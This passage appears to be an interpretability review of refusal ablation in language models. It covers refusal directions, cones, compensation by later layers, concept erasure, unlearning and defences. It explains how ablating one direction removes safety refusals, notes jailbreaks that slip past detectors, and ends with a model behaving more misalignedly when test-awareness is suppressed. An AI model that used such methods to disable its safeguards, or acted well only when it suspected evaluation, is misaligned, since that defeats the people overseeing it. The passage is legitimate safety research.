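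The researchers also fine-tuned models to comply with harmful requests. Refusals declined, but the activations for harmful requests at the end of the instruction stayed about as close to the harmful average as before. Fine-tuning can therefore change a model's behaviour while leaving information about harmfulness readable in its activations.

Weng, He and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses*, looked for the parts of a transformer that produce each signal. They compared 18 base models with their fine-tuned versions. To measure how far an activation $h$ favours refusal, they converted it into a score $z_t(h)$ for each possible next token $t$, as though the model had stopped there, and computed

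$$\mathrm{RES}(h)=\log\sum_{t\in\mathcal R}e^{z_t(h)}-\log\sum_{t\in\mathcal C}e^{z_t(h)}$$

where $\mathcal R$ is a set of tokens typical of refusals and $\mathcal C$ a set typical of compliance. The change in this score when an attention or MLP step adds its output shows how much that step contributes to refusal. Weng and colleagues then subtracted the average change for harmless prompts from the average change for harmful ones.

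In all 36 models, linear probes detected harmfulness better from attention outputs than from MLP outputs. Fine-tuning did not systematically improve detection, but it increased the MLPs' contribution to refusal in all 18 pairs. The last quarter of the layers supplied a median of 23% of the MLPs' positive contribution before fine-tuning and 64% afterwards.

In six models that write out their reasoning before they answer, probes could detect harmfulness throughout the reasoning, but strong contributions to refusal appeared only where the answer began. For some jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's refusals, the model also seemed to recognize the harm but contributed little towards refusing. For others, both signals were weak.

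These findings fit the idea that fine-tuning connects refusal to a harm signal already present in the base model. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* adds some support with results from OLMo-3. The chat model's refusal direction had a cosine of only 0.155 with the direction obtained from the same contrast in the base model, about twice the paper's estimate for chance.

The same paper swapped parts of the moral subspace between 42 pairs of matched requests. Swapping wider parts changed the model's moral judgment more, but the effect on refusal levelled off at what a single harm direction could produce. If refusal in this model depends on so little, deleting a single direction could well stop it and leave the rest of the model's moral information in place.

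Llama 3.1's refusals seemed to depend on broader moral content. It was also the model that kept about half of its refusals after ablation at one layer. This fits the explanation, but the strongest evidence for it, the swapping experiment, covers only OLMo-3.

### Concept cones

Wollschläger and colleagues looked for refusal directions by gradient descent instead of averaging activations. They required that adding more of a direction should make refusal more likely, and that deleting it should stop refusals of harmful requests while leaving answers to harmless ones unchanged. They then searched for whole families of such directions, which they call concept cones. A cone with $N$ dimensions contains every combination

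$$\lambda_1b_1+\dots+\lambda_Nb_N,\qquad \lambda_i\ge 0$$

of $N$ perpendicular unit vectors, except the zero vector. The coefficients cannot be negative because reversing a direction would reverse its effect on refusal.

"The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models" reports cones of refusal directions with up to five dimensions in models from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families. The test for each cone was to ablate 256 directions sampled from it, one at a time. The weakest directions became much less effective as the number of dimensions grew, particularly in smaller models. The search still found cones at five dimensions, but saying that refusal has five equally good dimensions would overstate the result.

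Two perpendicular directions can belong to the same mechanism. If $u$ and $v$ are perpendicular, deleting $v$ from an activation leaves its component along $u$ unchanged, but only at that point in the model. The next layer computes its output from the edited activation and may write less along $u$. Wollschläger and colleagues trained a refusal direction perpendicular to the difference in means and found that ablating either one weakened the other in later layers.

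They therefore proposed a stricter criterion, representational independence. Two directions meet it if ablating one does not change the cosine between the activations and the other at any layer. Several directions nearly met it and still affected refusal, although each additional direction had less effect. The researchers conclude that several independent mechanisms contribute to refusal. However, they trained all the directions towards the same target answers, which may have limited how different the directions could be.

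### Different reasons for refusing

A model may also refuse because a request is unclear or because it lacks a necessary ability. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* computed a difference-in-means vector for each of 11 categories, including hate speech, unqualified professional advice, incomplete requests and questions that treat the model as a person. The cosines between vectors for different categories were typically between 0.4 and 0.6, and some pairs were nearly perpendicular. Vectors estimated from different samples of prompts within one category usually had cosines above 0.95, so sampling noise can't explain the differences between categories.

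Adding any of these directions nevertheless made the models refuse most harmful prompts, and refusals of harmless prompts rose about as fast. The directions differed in the kind of refusal they produced. When the researchers added the direction for incomplete requests and asked how to steal money from an old lady, the model replied that it did not understand the question. The effect on style was clearest in Gemma 2 9B. Adding the direction for questions that treat the model as a person made Gemma cite its limitations in every refusal, while Llama 3 and Qwen still mostly gave safety reasons.

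To see what the directions had in common, the researchers used sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite an activation as a combination of a few entries from a large dictionary of learned features. A small group of features recurred across the 11 categories, while many others occurred in only one or a few. These shared features may explain why such different directions have similar effects.

The ablation results are harder to interpret. The paper reports that deleting the safety direction made safety refusals collapse, while about 30% to 50% of refusals of incomplete, unsupported and similar requests survived. But on a pooled test set, deleting the same direction reversed only 2% to 14% of refusals, depending on the model. The mix of request types in the pool may explain part of the gap. The surviving refusals are still good evidence that the safety direction does not control every kind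 of refusal.

*Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* found a similar separation in Gemma 2 9B, using sparse-autoencoder features instead of one direction. Suppressing features associated with harmful requests lowered refusals of those requests from 100% to 55%, while the model still refused all questions about its own instructions. Suppressing features associated with questions about its instructions lowered refusals of those questions from 100% to 35%, while the model still refused 95% of harmful requests.

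Those percentages come from a program that looks for refusal phrases. A language model also judged the answers, with different results. It distinguished formal refusals from deflections, which avoid the request without saying no.

| Prompts | Features suppressed | Formal refusal | Deflection | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | none | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Harmful requests | harm | 70% | 5% | 25% |
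| Questions about its instructions | none | 65% | 35% | 0% |
| Questions about its instructions | self-reference | 40% | 50% | 10% |

For questions about the model's instructions, most of the lost refusals became deflections. The judge's compliance score rose by only 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 5, and the confidence interval included zero. For harmful requests, the lost refusals mostly became something other than deflection. Each row represents only 20 prompts, so the percentages are rough. Still, they show that counting refusal phrases can make an intervention look more effective than it is, because an answer may stop sounding like a refusal and still withhold the information.

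### The case for a single direction

The existence of other directions that also work does not contradict Arditi and colleagues' central result. The study of the 11 categories even gives it some support, since the categories share features and one direction computed from all of them together affected refusals of every kind. The cones are also compatible with a single process that researchers can influence in several ways. Ablating one of two perpendicular directions weakened the other, as one would expect if both fed into the same later computation.

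The argument is convincing as a claim about control, but it does not establish that refusal has only one direction, or that removing that direction also removes the concept behind it.

In the 2024 study, default system prompts preserved much of the refusal behaviour in some models after ablation. Ablated models also still refuse unclear or impossible requests, which is further evidence against the direction being necessary for refusal. One direction seems to account for most safety refusals in many open chat models, but how much refusal it leaves unexplained depends on the model and the type of request.

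### Whether later layers compensate

Later layers might compensate for an ablated component by contributing more to refusal than they normally do. If the refusal direction was ablated at every layer, they could do so only along other directions, but if only one layer was edited, they could also restore the deleted direction.

*Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026) ablated a harm direction at a single layer of Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B, and the refusal rate fell from about 94% to about 60%. Later layers may have recomputed the direction from what remained, much as BERT's later layers largely rebuilt part-of-speech information after INLP had removed it. Refusal may also have depended on other directions all along, and the experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. The models' answers were also only 50 tokens long, which left little room for a model to start complying and then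 refuse.

The results for Gemma 2 9B are ambiguous in the same way. Suppressing harm-related features raised the compliance score for harmful requests by 0.05 at layer 9 of 42 and by 0.85 at layer 20. Later layers may have compensated for the suppression at layer 9. However, the features there mostly concerned procedures, such as step-by-step guides, so refusal may not have depended on them.

Weng and colleagues came closer to testing for compensation. They changed the output of early attention steps, which shifted the final refusal score, then reran the model with the later MLP outputs reset to their values from an undisturbed run. If the later MLPs had been compensating, resetting them would have made the shift larger. The shift became substantially smaller, so these MLPs had been passing the change on. The weakening of perpendicular directions that Wollschläger and colleagues observed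 also looks like transmission, since compensation would have strengthened the other direction.

Some evidence points the other way. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* cites Prakash and colleagues (2026), who found "hydra" features that stay dormant unless someone suppresses earlier refusal features. Such features would be a clear case of compensation. These findings could both be true, because a network can transmit most disturbances and still have a few backup features. Neither Weng and colleagues' experiment nor the one on perpendicular directions was designed to find such features, and the first altered attention outputs instead of ablating the refusal direction.

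### Defensive training

The results on independent directions suggest that a defence against ablation would need refusal to depend on several signals, each strong enough to cause a refusal alone and unaffected by the loss of another. Ordinary fine-tuning evidently does not produce this in most open models. The finding that MLPs' contributions become concentrated in the last quarter of the layers suggests that fine-tuning may even make refusal depend on a narrower part of the network.

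*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* describes two methods of training a model to change its representations. Circuit breakers train the model to move its representations of harmful content into a perpendicular subspace. RepBend alters representations in a related way and reduces the success rate of attacks. In principle, a defence like circuit breakers could still work after the refusal direction is ablated, because it disrupts the harmful content and does not depend on the model refusing. But a lower success rate for attacks in general does not establish this, because a model can learn to resist hostile prompts and still depend on one direction to refuse.

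Weng and colleagues suggest that improving safety may require stronger contributions to refusal, since probes can already detect harmfulness in base models. Stronger contributions would make refusal more reliable in normal use, but ablation would still remove them if they all lay along the existing refusal direction.

The harmfulness signal can also be used directly. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* introduced Latent Guard, a detector that labels an instruction harmful if its activations are closer to the harmful average than to the harmless one. On Qwen 2, it recognized 75% of harmful requests that used persuasion to get past the model's refusals, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separate model trained for this purpose. On requests hidden in specially written templates, Latent Guard recognized 53.5% and Llama Guard 3 recognized 91.4%. Some persuasive prompts also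 moved the activations towards the harmless average, so the signal can be manipulated.

Latent Guard kept working after the researchers fine-tuned models to comply with harmful requests. It might also work after the refusal direction is ablated, because that direction overlaps little with the harmfulness direction in Llama 2, but this would need testing. It would protect only models that a developer runs on their own servers, because anyone who can edit a model's activations can also run it without the detector.

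## Whether the lesson about recoverable information was carried over

Few experiments have looked for harmfulness in a model's activations after ablation, although work on word embeddings had shown the need for such tests by 2019. Gonen and Goldberg found that a word's gender leaning can still be recovered from its vector after the vector's whole component along the gender direction is removed. They concluded that debiasing methods "should not be trusted for providing gender-neutral modeling". The practical lesson is that anyone who removes a concept should then test whether it can still be recovered. Researchers who ablate directions in language models could have learned this from the 2019 paper, from the erasure methods that followed it, or by running into the same problem themselves.

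### The citation trail

Arditi and colleagues cite Bolukbasi and colleagues twice, once to support the hypothesis that language models represent concepts as directions and once to support the claim that directions behave more like features than single neurons do. They cite the erasure work (INLP, mean projection, LEACE, SAL and Belrose's blog post) in one sentence, to support the claim that the assumption of linear features "has been effective for erasing concepts from language models". Gonen and Goldberg's 2019 paper is not in the reference list, though both are listed there as co-authors of INLP.

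So the refusal paper took up the methods but not the warning that had prompted them. A reader who met these methods only through that one sentence would think of them as successes. They do succeed against linear probes, but nonlinear probes could still recover gender after both INLP and mean projection.

A missing citation is weak evidence that a lesson has been forgotten, though. *LEACE* also cites Bolukbasi and colleagues but not Gonen and Goldberg, yet it tests for recoverable information at least as carefully as any other paper in this line of work, by training new classifiers on the edited vectors. Ravfogel, the lead author of INLP, co-wrote *LEACE*, so he probably brought the idea with him. *LEACE* also cites an earlier paper by Elazar and Goldberg on removing demographic attributes from text data.

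*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) uses the same subtraction as the 2016 paper but does not cite that paper, Gonen and Goldberg, INLP or LEACE. Its account of the method's origins begins with 2023 work on steering language models. It measures the effect of ablation with WildGuard, a separate model that labels answers as refusals or compliance.

Other recent researchers did try to recover information after a projection. The study of harm subcategories trained new probes on projected activations, and the study of OLMo-3 probed for moral content after ablation. The practice has continued in some work, but it does not seem to have become as routine as reporting refusal scores.

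The related-work section of the 2024 paper also contains a reason to run such a test. It cites *Representation Engineering* (2023), which found that adding apparently nonsensical strings to a prompt barely changed a model's representation of harmfulness. Arditi and colleagues contrast this with their own finding that such a string suppressed the refusal direction. Both findings can be true if the model still represents the request as harmful but doesn't refuse it, and the later work on harmfulness and refusal at different tokens suggests roughly that.

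### The charge

Someone who thinks the field forgot the lesson could argue like this:

1. Removing a measured direction can leave the concept recoverable.
2. Refusal ablation removes one measured direction.
3. Researchers judged its success by the model's behaviour alone.
4. They therefore do not know whether they removed the concept.

Projection can leave information about a concept recoverable. A 2019 study found that most words' gender leaning could still be read from their embeddings after projection, and even an edit that makes the class averages exactly equal does not protect against nonlinear probes.

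The second premise is true, but "measured" obscures an important difference. The gender direction was used to measure a word's gender association, and Gonen and Goldberg objected that it "does not determine" that association.

Arditi and colleagues chose their direction by its effect on the model's behavior. They computed a candidate for every layer and every template token after the instruction (160 in Llama 3 8B) and tested each on a small validation set. Adding the candidate to the model's activations on harmless prompts had to make refusal more likely than not, and deleting it had to leave the model's predictions on harmless prompts nearly unchanged. Of those that passed, they kept the one whose deletion most reduced refusals of harmful requests. They also excluded the last layers, because a direction there might simply represent the word "I", which begins many refusals.

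The 2019 criticism therefore applies only in part to the refusal direction. When Bolukbasi and colleagues removed the gender direction, nobody had tested whether it determined anything, whereas the refusal direction was chosen because it controlled refusal. The narrower point that other directions may contain the same information still applies.

The third premise is also largely true. The refusal score, the safety score and the test of predictions on harmless prompts all concern what the model outputs. An experiment in the same paper shows how little such scores reveal about the information left behind. As an alternative to ablation, the researchers subtracted the whole difference in means, $\delta$, from every activation at one layer of Llama 3 8B. The results were almost the same:

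| Intervention | Answers with a refusal phrase | Answers classified as safe | Loss on the model's own text |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 97% | 0.195 |
| Ablation | 1% | 15% | 0.213 |
| Subtracting $\delta$ | 1% | 16% | 0.441 |

The two interventions treat the information very differently. Subtraction moves every activation at that layer by the same amount, so the average harmful activation is exactly as far from the average harmless one as before:

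$$(\mu_{\text{harmful}}-\delta)-(\mu_{\text{harmless}}-\delta)=\mu_{\text{harmful}}-\mu_{\text{harmless}}$$

A probe retrained on activations that have all been shifted by the same vector would only need a new constant to work as well as it did on the originals. Harmfulness therefore stays fully readable at that layer, even though the model stops refusing. Ablation at least deletes the component along the refusal direction. The refusal and safety scores don't distinguish shifting from ablation, so they can't be used to show that a concept is gone.

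The conclusion follows, but it is an objection only if somebody claimed to have removed the concept. The 2024 paper does not make that claim where it defines the method. It correctly says that ablation "effectively prevents the model from ever representing this direction", and it acknowledges that the direction's meaning is unclear. Its title and its claim that the direction is necessary and sufficient for refusal go further.

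### What a change in behaviour can establish

A defender of ablation could reply that it was meant to test whether the model uses a direction, not to erase information. A change in behaviour shows that the model does use it, even if a probe might still recover the information.

*LEACE* explains that a model can use a concept only if its hidden states contain information about it. If no classifier can find the concept, and the classifiers are expressive enough compared with the model, the model cannot be using it. But a classifier may find a concept that the model does not use.

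An invented model makes the reply more precise. Suppose it computes two signals of harm for each request. The signal $a$ is present at the layer where researchers measure their direction. A later layer computes $b$ independently and writes it along a perpendicular direction. A typical harmful request has $a=3$ and $b=2$, and a harmless one has zero for both. Researchers delete $a$ from harmful requests and raise it to 3 in harmless ones. The outcome depends on the rule by which the model refuses:

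| The model refuses when | Harmful request with $a$ deleted | Harmless request with $a$ raised to 3 | What $b$ does |
|---|---|---|---|
| $a>2.5$ | answers | refuses | nothing |
| $a+b>2.5$ | answers | refuses | tips some requests into refusal |
| $a>2.5$ or $b>1.5$ | refuses | refuses | causes refusal by itself |

After $a$ was deleted, a probe could read harmfulness perfectly from $b$ under all three rules, so we can't tell from the probe's success which rule the model follows. If the model refuses when $a>2.5$, the reply is entirely right, because the leftover information is real but does not affect what the model does.

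If the model refuses when $a+b>2.5$, the two experiments give the same results, but $b$ matters. The model refuses a milder request with $a=1$ and $b=2$, but would answer it without $b$. Suppose also that a system prompt asking for safe answers lowers the threshold to 1.5. The model with $a$ deleted would then refuse typical harmful requests again because of $b$ alone. This is one possible explanation of why Llama 2's default system prompt restored much of its caution after ablation.

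To find out whether $b$ matters, researchers have to change $b$ while leaving $a$ alone. The experiment that swapped parts of the moral subspace in OLMo-3 did something similar and gave some evidence that most of the moral information played little part in refusing. This kind of experiment tests the reply better than either a probe or ablation alone.

The reply fails for the third rule, under which either signal can cause a refusal. Deleting $a$ changes nothing because the leftover information can still cause the refusal, so a researcher might wrongly conclude that the model doesn't use $a$. A change in behaviour after a deletion is informative even if the deletion was incomplete, but a lack of change is informative only if the researcher knows that nothing usable remained.

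In their work on amnesic probing, Elazar and colleagues used INLP to remove phrase boundaries from BERT's last layer and found that its accuracy did not fall. They inferred that BERT did not need phrase boundaries in that layer, although INLP had removed only linearly recoverable information. The inference seems reasonable for the last layer, which feeds an almost linear output step, but it would be much weaker in the middle of the network.

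A change in behaviour can also mislead if the edit damages something else. *LEACE* describes the ideal intervention as one that erases only the target concept and keeps everything else fixed. Ablating the refusal direction comes fairly close by the 2024 paper's measures, since most test scores barely moved. Subtraction shows why side effects need checking, because it more than doubled the model's loss on its own text while the refusal scores stayed the same.

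### "Necessary and sufficient"

In causal analysis, a mediator is something through which a cause produces its effect. Saying that a single direction mediates refusal suggests that harmful requests cause refusals only through that direction. Calling the direction "necessary" implies that the model cannot refuse without it, and calling it "sufficient" implies that adding it is enough to make the model refuse. Deleting and adding the direction are the right experiments for testing these claims, but the results support only weaker wording.

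System prompts and other kinds of refusal both challenge the claim that the safety direction is necessary for refusal. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, deleting that direction reversed at most about 14% of the refusals in a mixed pool. About 65% of the prompts in the pool concerned content policy, so the other kinds of request can explain only part of this failure. Deleting a direction computed from all 11 categories together reversed far more refusals but not all of them, with 87.1% reversed in Qwen 7B, 69.5% in Llama 3 8B and 81.1% in Gemma 2 9B.

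The evidence on sufficiency is stronger but uneven. Arditi and colleagues added each direction while the model processed harmless validation prompts and measured the log-odds that the first token of its answer would be typical of a refusal, where zero means even odds. The chosen direction gave an average of 7.7 in Llama 3 8B, which is near certainty, but only 0.13 in Llama 3 70B, or a probability of about 53%. The direction in the 70B model therefore only just met the researchers' condition for sufficiency, although the first token is a rough proxy for a refusal and the model may refuse more often than this suggests.

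Finding a direction that is sufficient to cause refusal also does not show that the model normally uses it to refuse, because several rather different directions can be sufficient. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* added each of its 11 directions to Gemma 2 9B at high strength, and with every one the model refused at least 92% of the harmful prompts and at least 93% of the benign ones.

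These difficulties all come from the model's behaviour rather than from a probe. Some refusals continued after ablation, and other directions could also cause refusals. A probe that found harmfulness after ablation would not refute the claim of necessity, because the model might not use the information the probe had found. The 2019 lesson is useful here mainly as a reason to suspect that other directions contain related information. They probably do, so researchers have to test whether that information affects the model's behaviour.

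In its discussion of limitations, the 2024 paper describes itself more modestly, as "more of an existence proof that such a direction exists". The evidence supports this description well, because the researchers selected their direction for its effects and then confirmed those effects on separate prompts. They showed that many open chat models contain a direction with strong control over refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* makes a weaker claim, that its interventions test the "representational relevance" of directions and do not establish causal mediation. Researchers have become more cautious about claiming causation, even where they have not started checking for leftover information.

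### When removal is meant to protect

*LEACE* gives two reasons to erase a concept. One is interpretability, to see how a model's behaviour changes without the concept, and the other is fairness, to stop a system from using an attribute such as gender or race. The two purposes require different standards of evidence because different systems process the resulting vectors.

In an interpretability experiment, the rest of the model uses the edited vectors, and it stays fixed, so researchers can run it and see what changes. In a fairness application, the program that uses them may be a classifier that somebody trains later. Gonen and Goldberg worried about such a classifier for résumés, which would learn any signal that helped it reproduce past decisions. Similarly, refitting the profession classifier on BERT's vectors undid most of the reduction LEACE had made in its gender gap. Testing one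 existing program is not enough in these cases, because a new or retrained one can learn from whatever information remains.

A language model may also learn new ways to recover an erased concept if its training continues. *LEACE* suggests that developers might one day build erasure into training, so that a model learns under the constraint of never representing some concept. It leaves open whether training would then "circumvent" the constraint by encoding the concept nonlinearly. A developer who did this for safety reasons could not rely on the model's good behaviour at the end of training. They would also need to know whether the model still encoded the concept in another form.

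Machine unlearning is the clearest case of removing information from a language model as a safeguard. Developers try to remove dangerous knowledge from a trained model so that the model cannot help a malicious user even if its refusals fail. They usually first test whether the model can still answer questions on the topic. As with the refusal score, wrong answers could mean that the knowledge is gone or only that it no longer affects the output.

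Unlearning researchers came to treat the difference between hiding information and removing it as central. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) tested whether knowledge learned in pretraining survived several unlearning methods. They recovered 88% of the models' pre-unlearning accuracy, measured on facts they had not supplied during the recovery. The 2019 classifier test likewise scored the classifier on words outside its training set. Success on unseen items shows that the information was already there, whereas testing on the supplied items would measure only how quickly a system can learn something new.

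Work on fine-tuning had produced similar findings. The 2024 refusal paper by Arditi and colleagues cites a study from the same year in which Lee and colleagues trained a model to be less toxic, then undid the change by adjusting a small number of weights. The paper thus places its own result among studies of behaviour that training suppresses without removing what produces it. Safety researchers had learned much of the 2019 lesson from this work, though they seldom connected it with word embeddings.

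Refusal ablation removes a safeguard, so nobody relies on it to hide information. Any information about harmfulness left in the model is, if anything, helpful, because a detector could use it. The debiasing standard, that the removed information should not be recoverable, would apply to someone who ablated a direction for deception or a dangerous topic and then called the model safe.

Tests of whether a model detects that it is being tested fall between these cases. A model that detects an evaluation may behave better than in ordinary use. In safety tests reported in its 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic suppressed internal representations associated with being tested. In some cases, the model showed moderately more misaligned behaviour than when Anthropic suppressed random representations.

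The comparison with random representations controls for general damage to the model, but it doesn't check whether tests can still be told apart from real use in the edited activations. If behaviour got worse, the suppressed representations had probably been helping to keep it good, even if the model still had some suspicion left. If behaviour stayed good, the model may behave well whether or not it suspects a test, or it may have recognised the test by other means. Only the first explanation is reassuring, and a developer who wants to rely on it needs evidence that the model no longer suspected a test.
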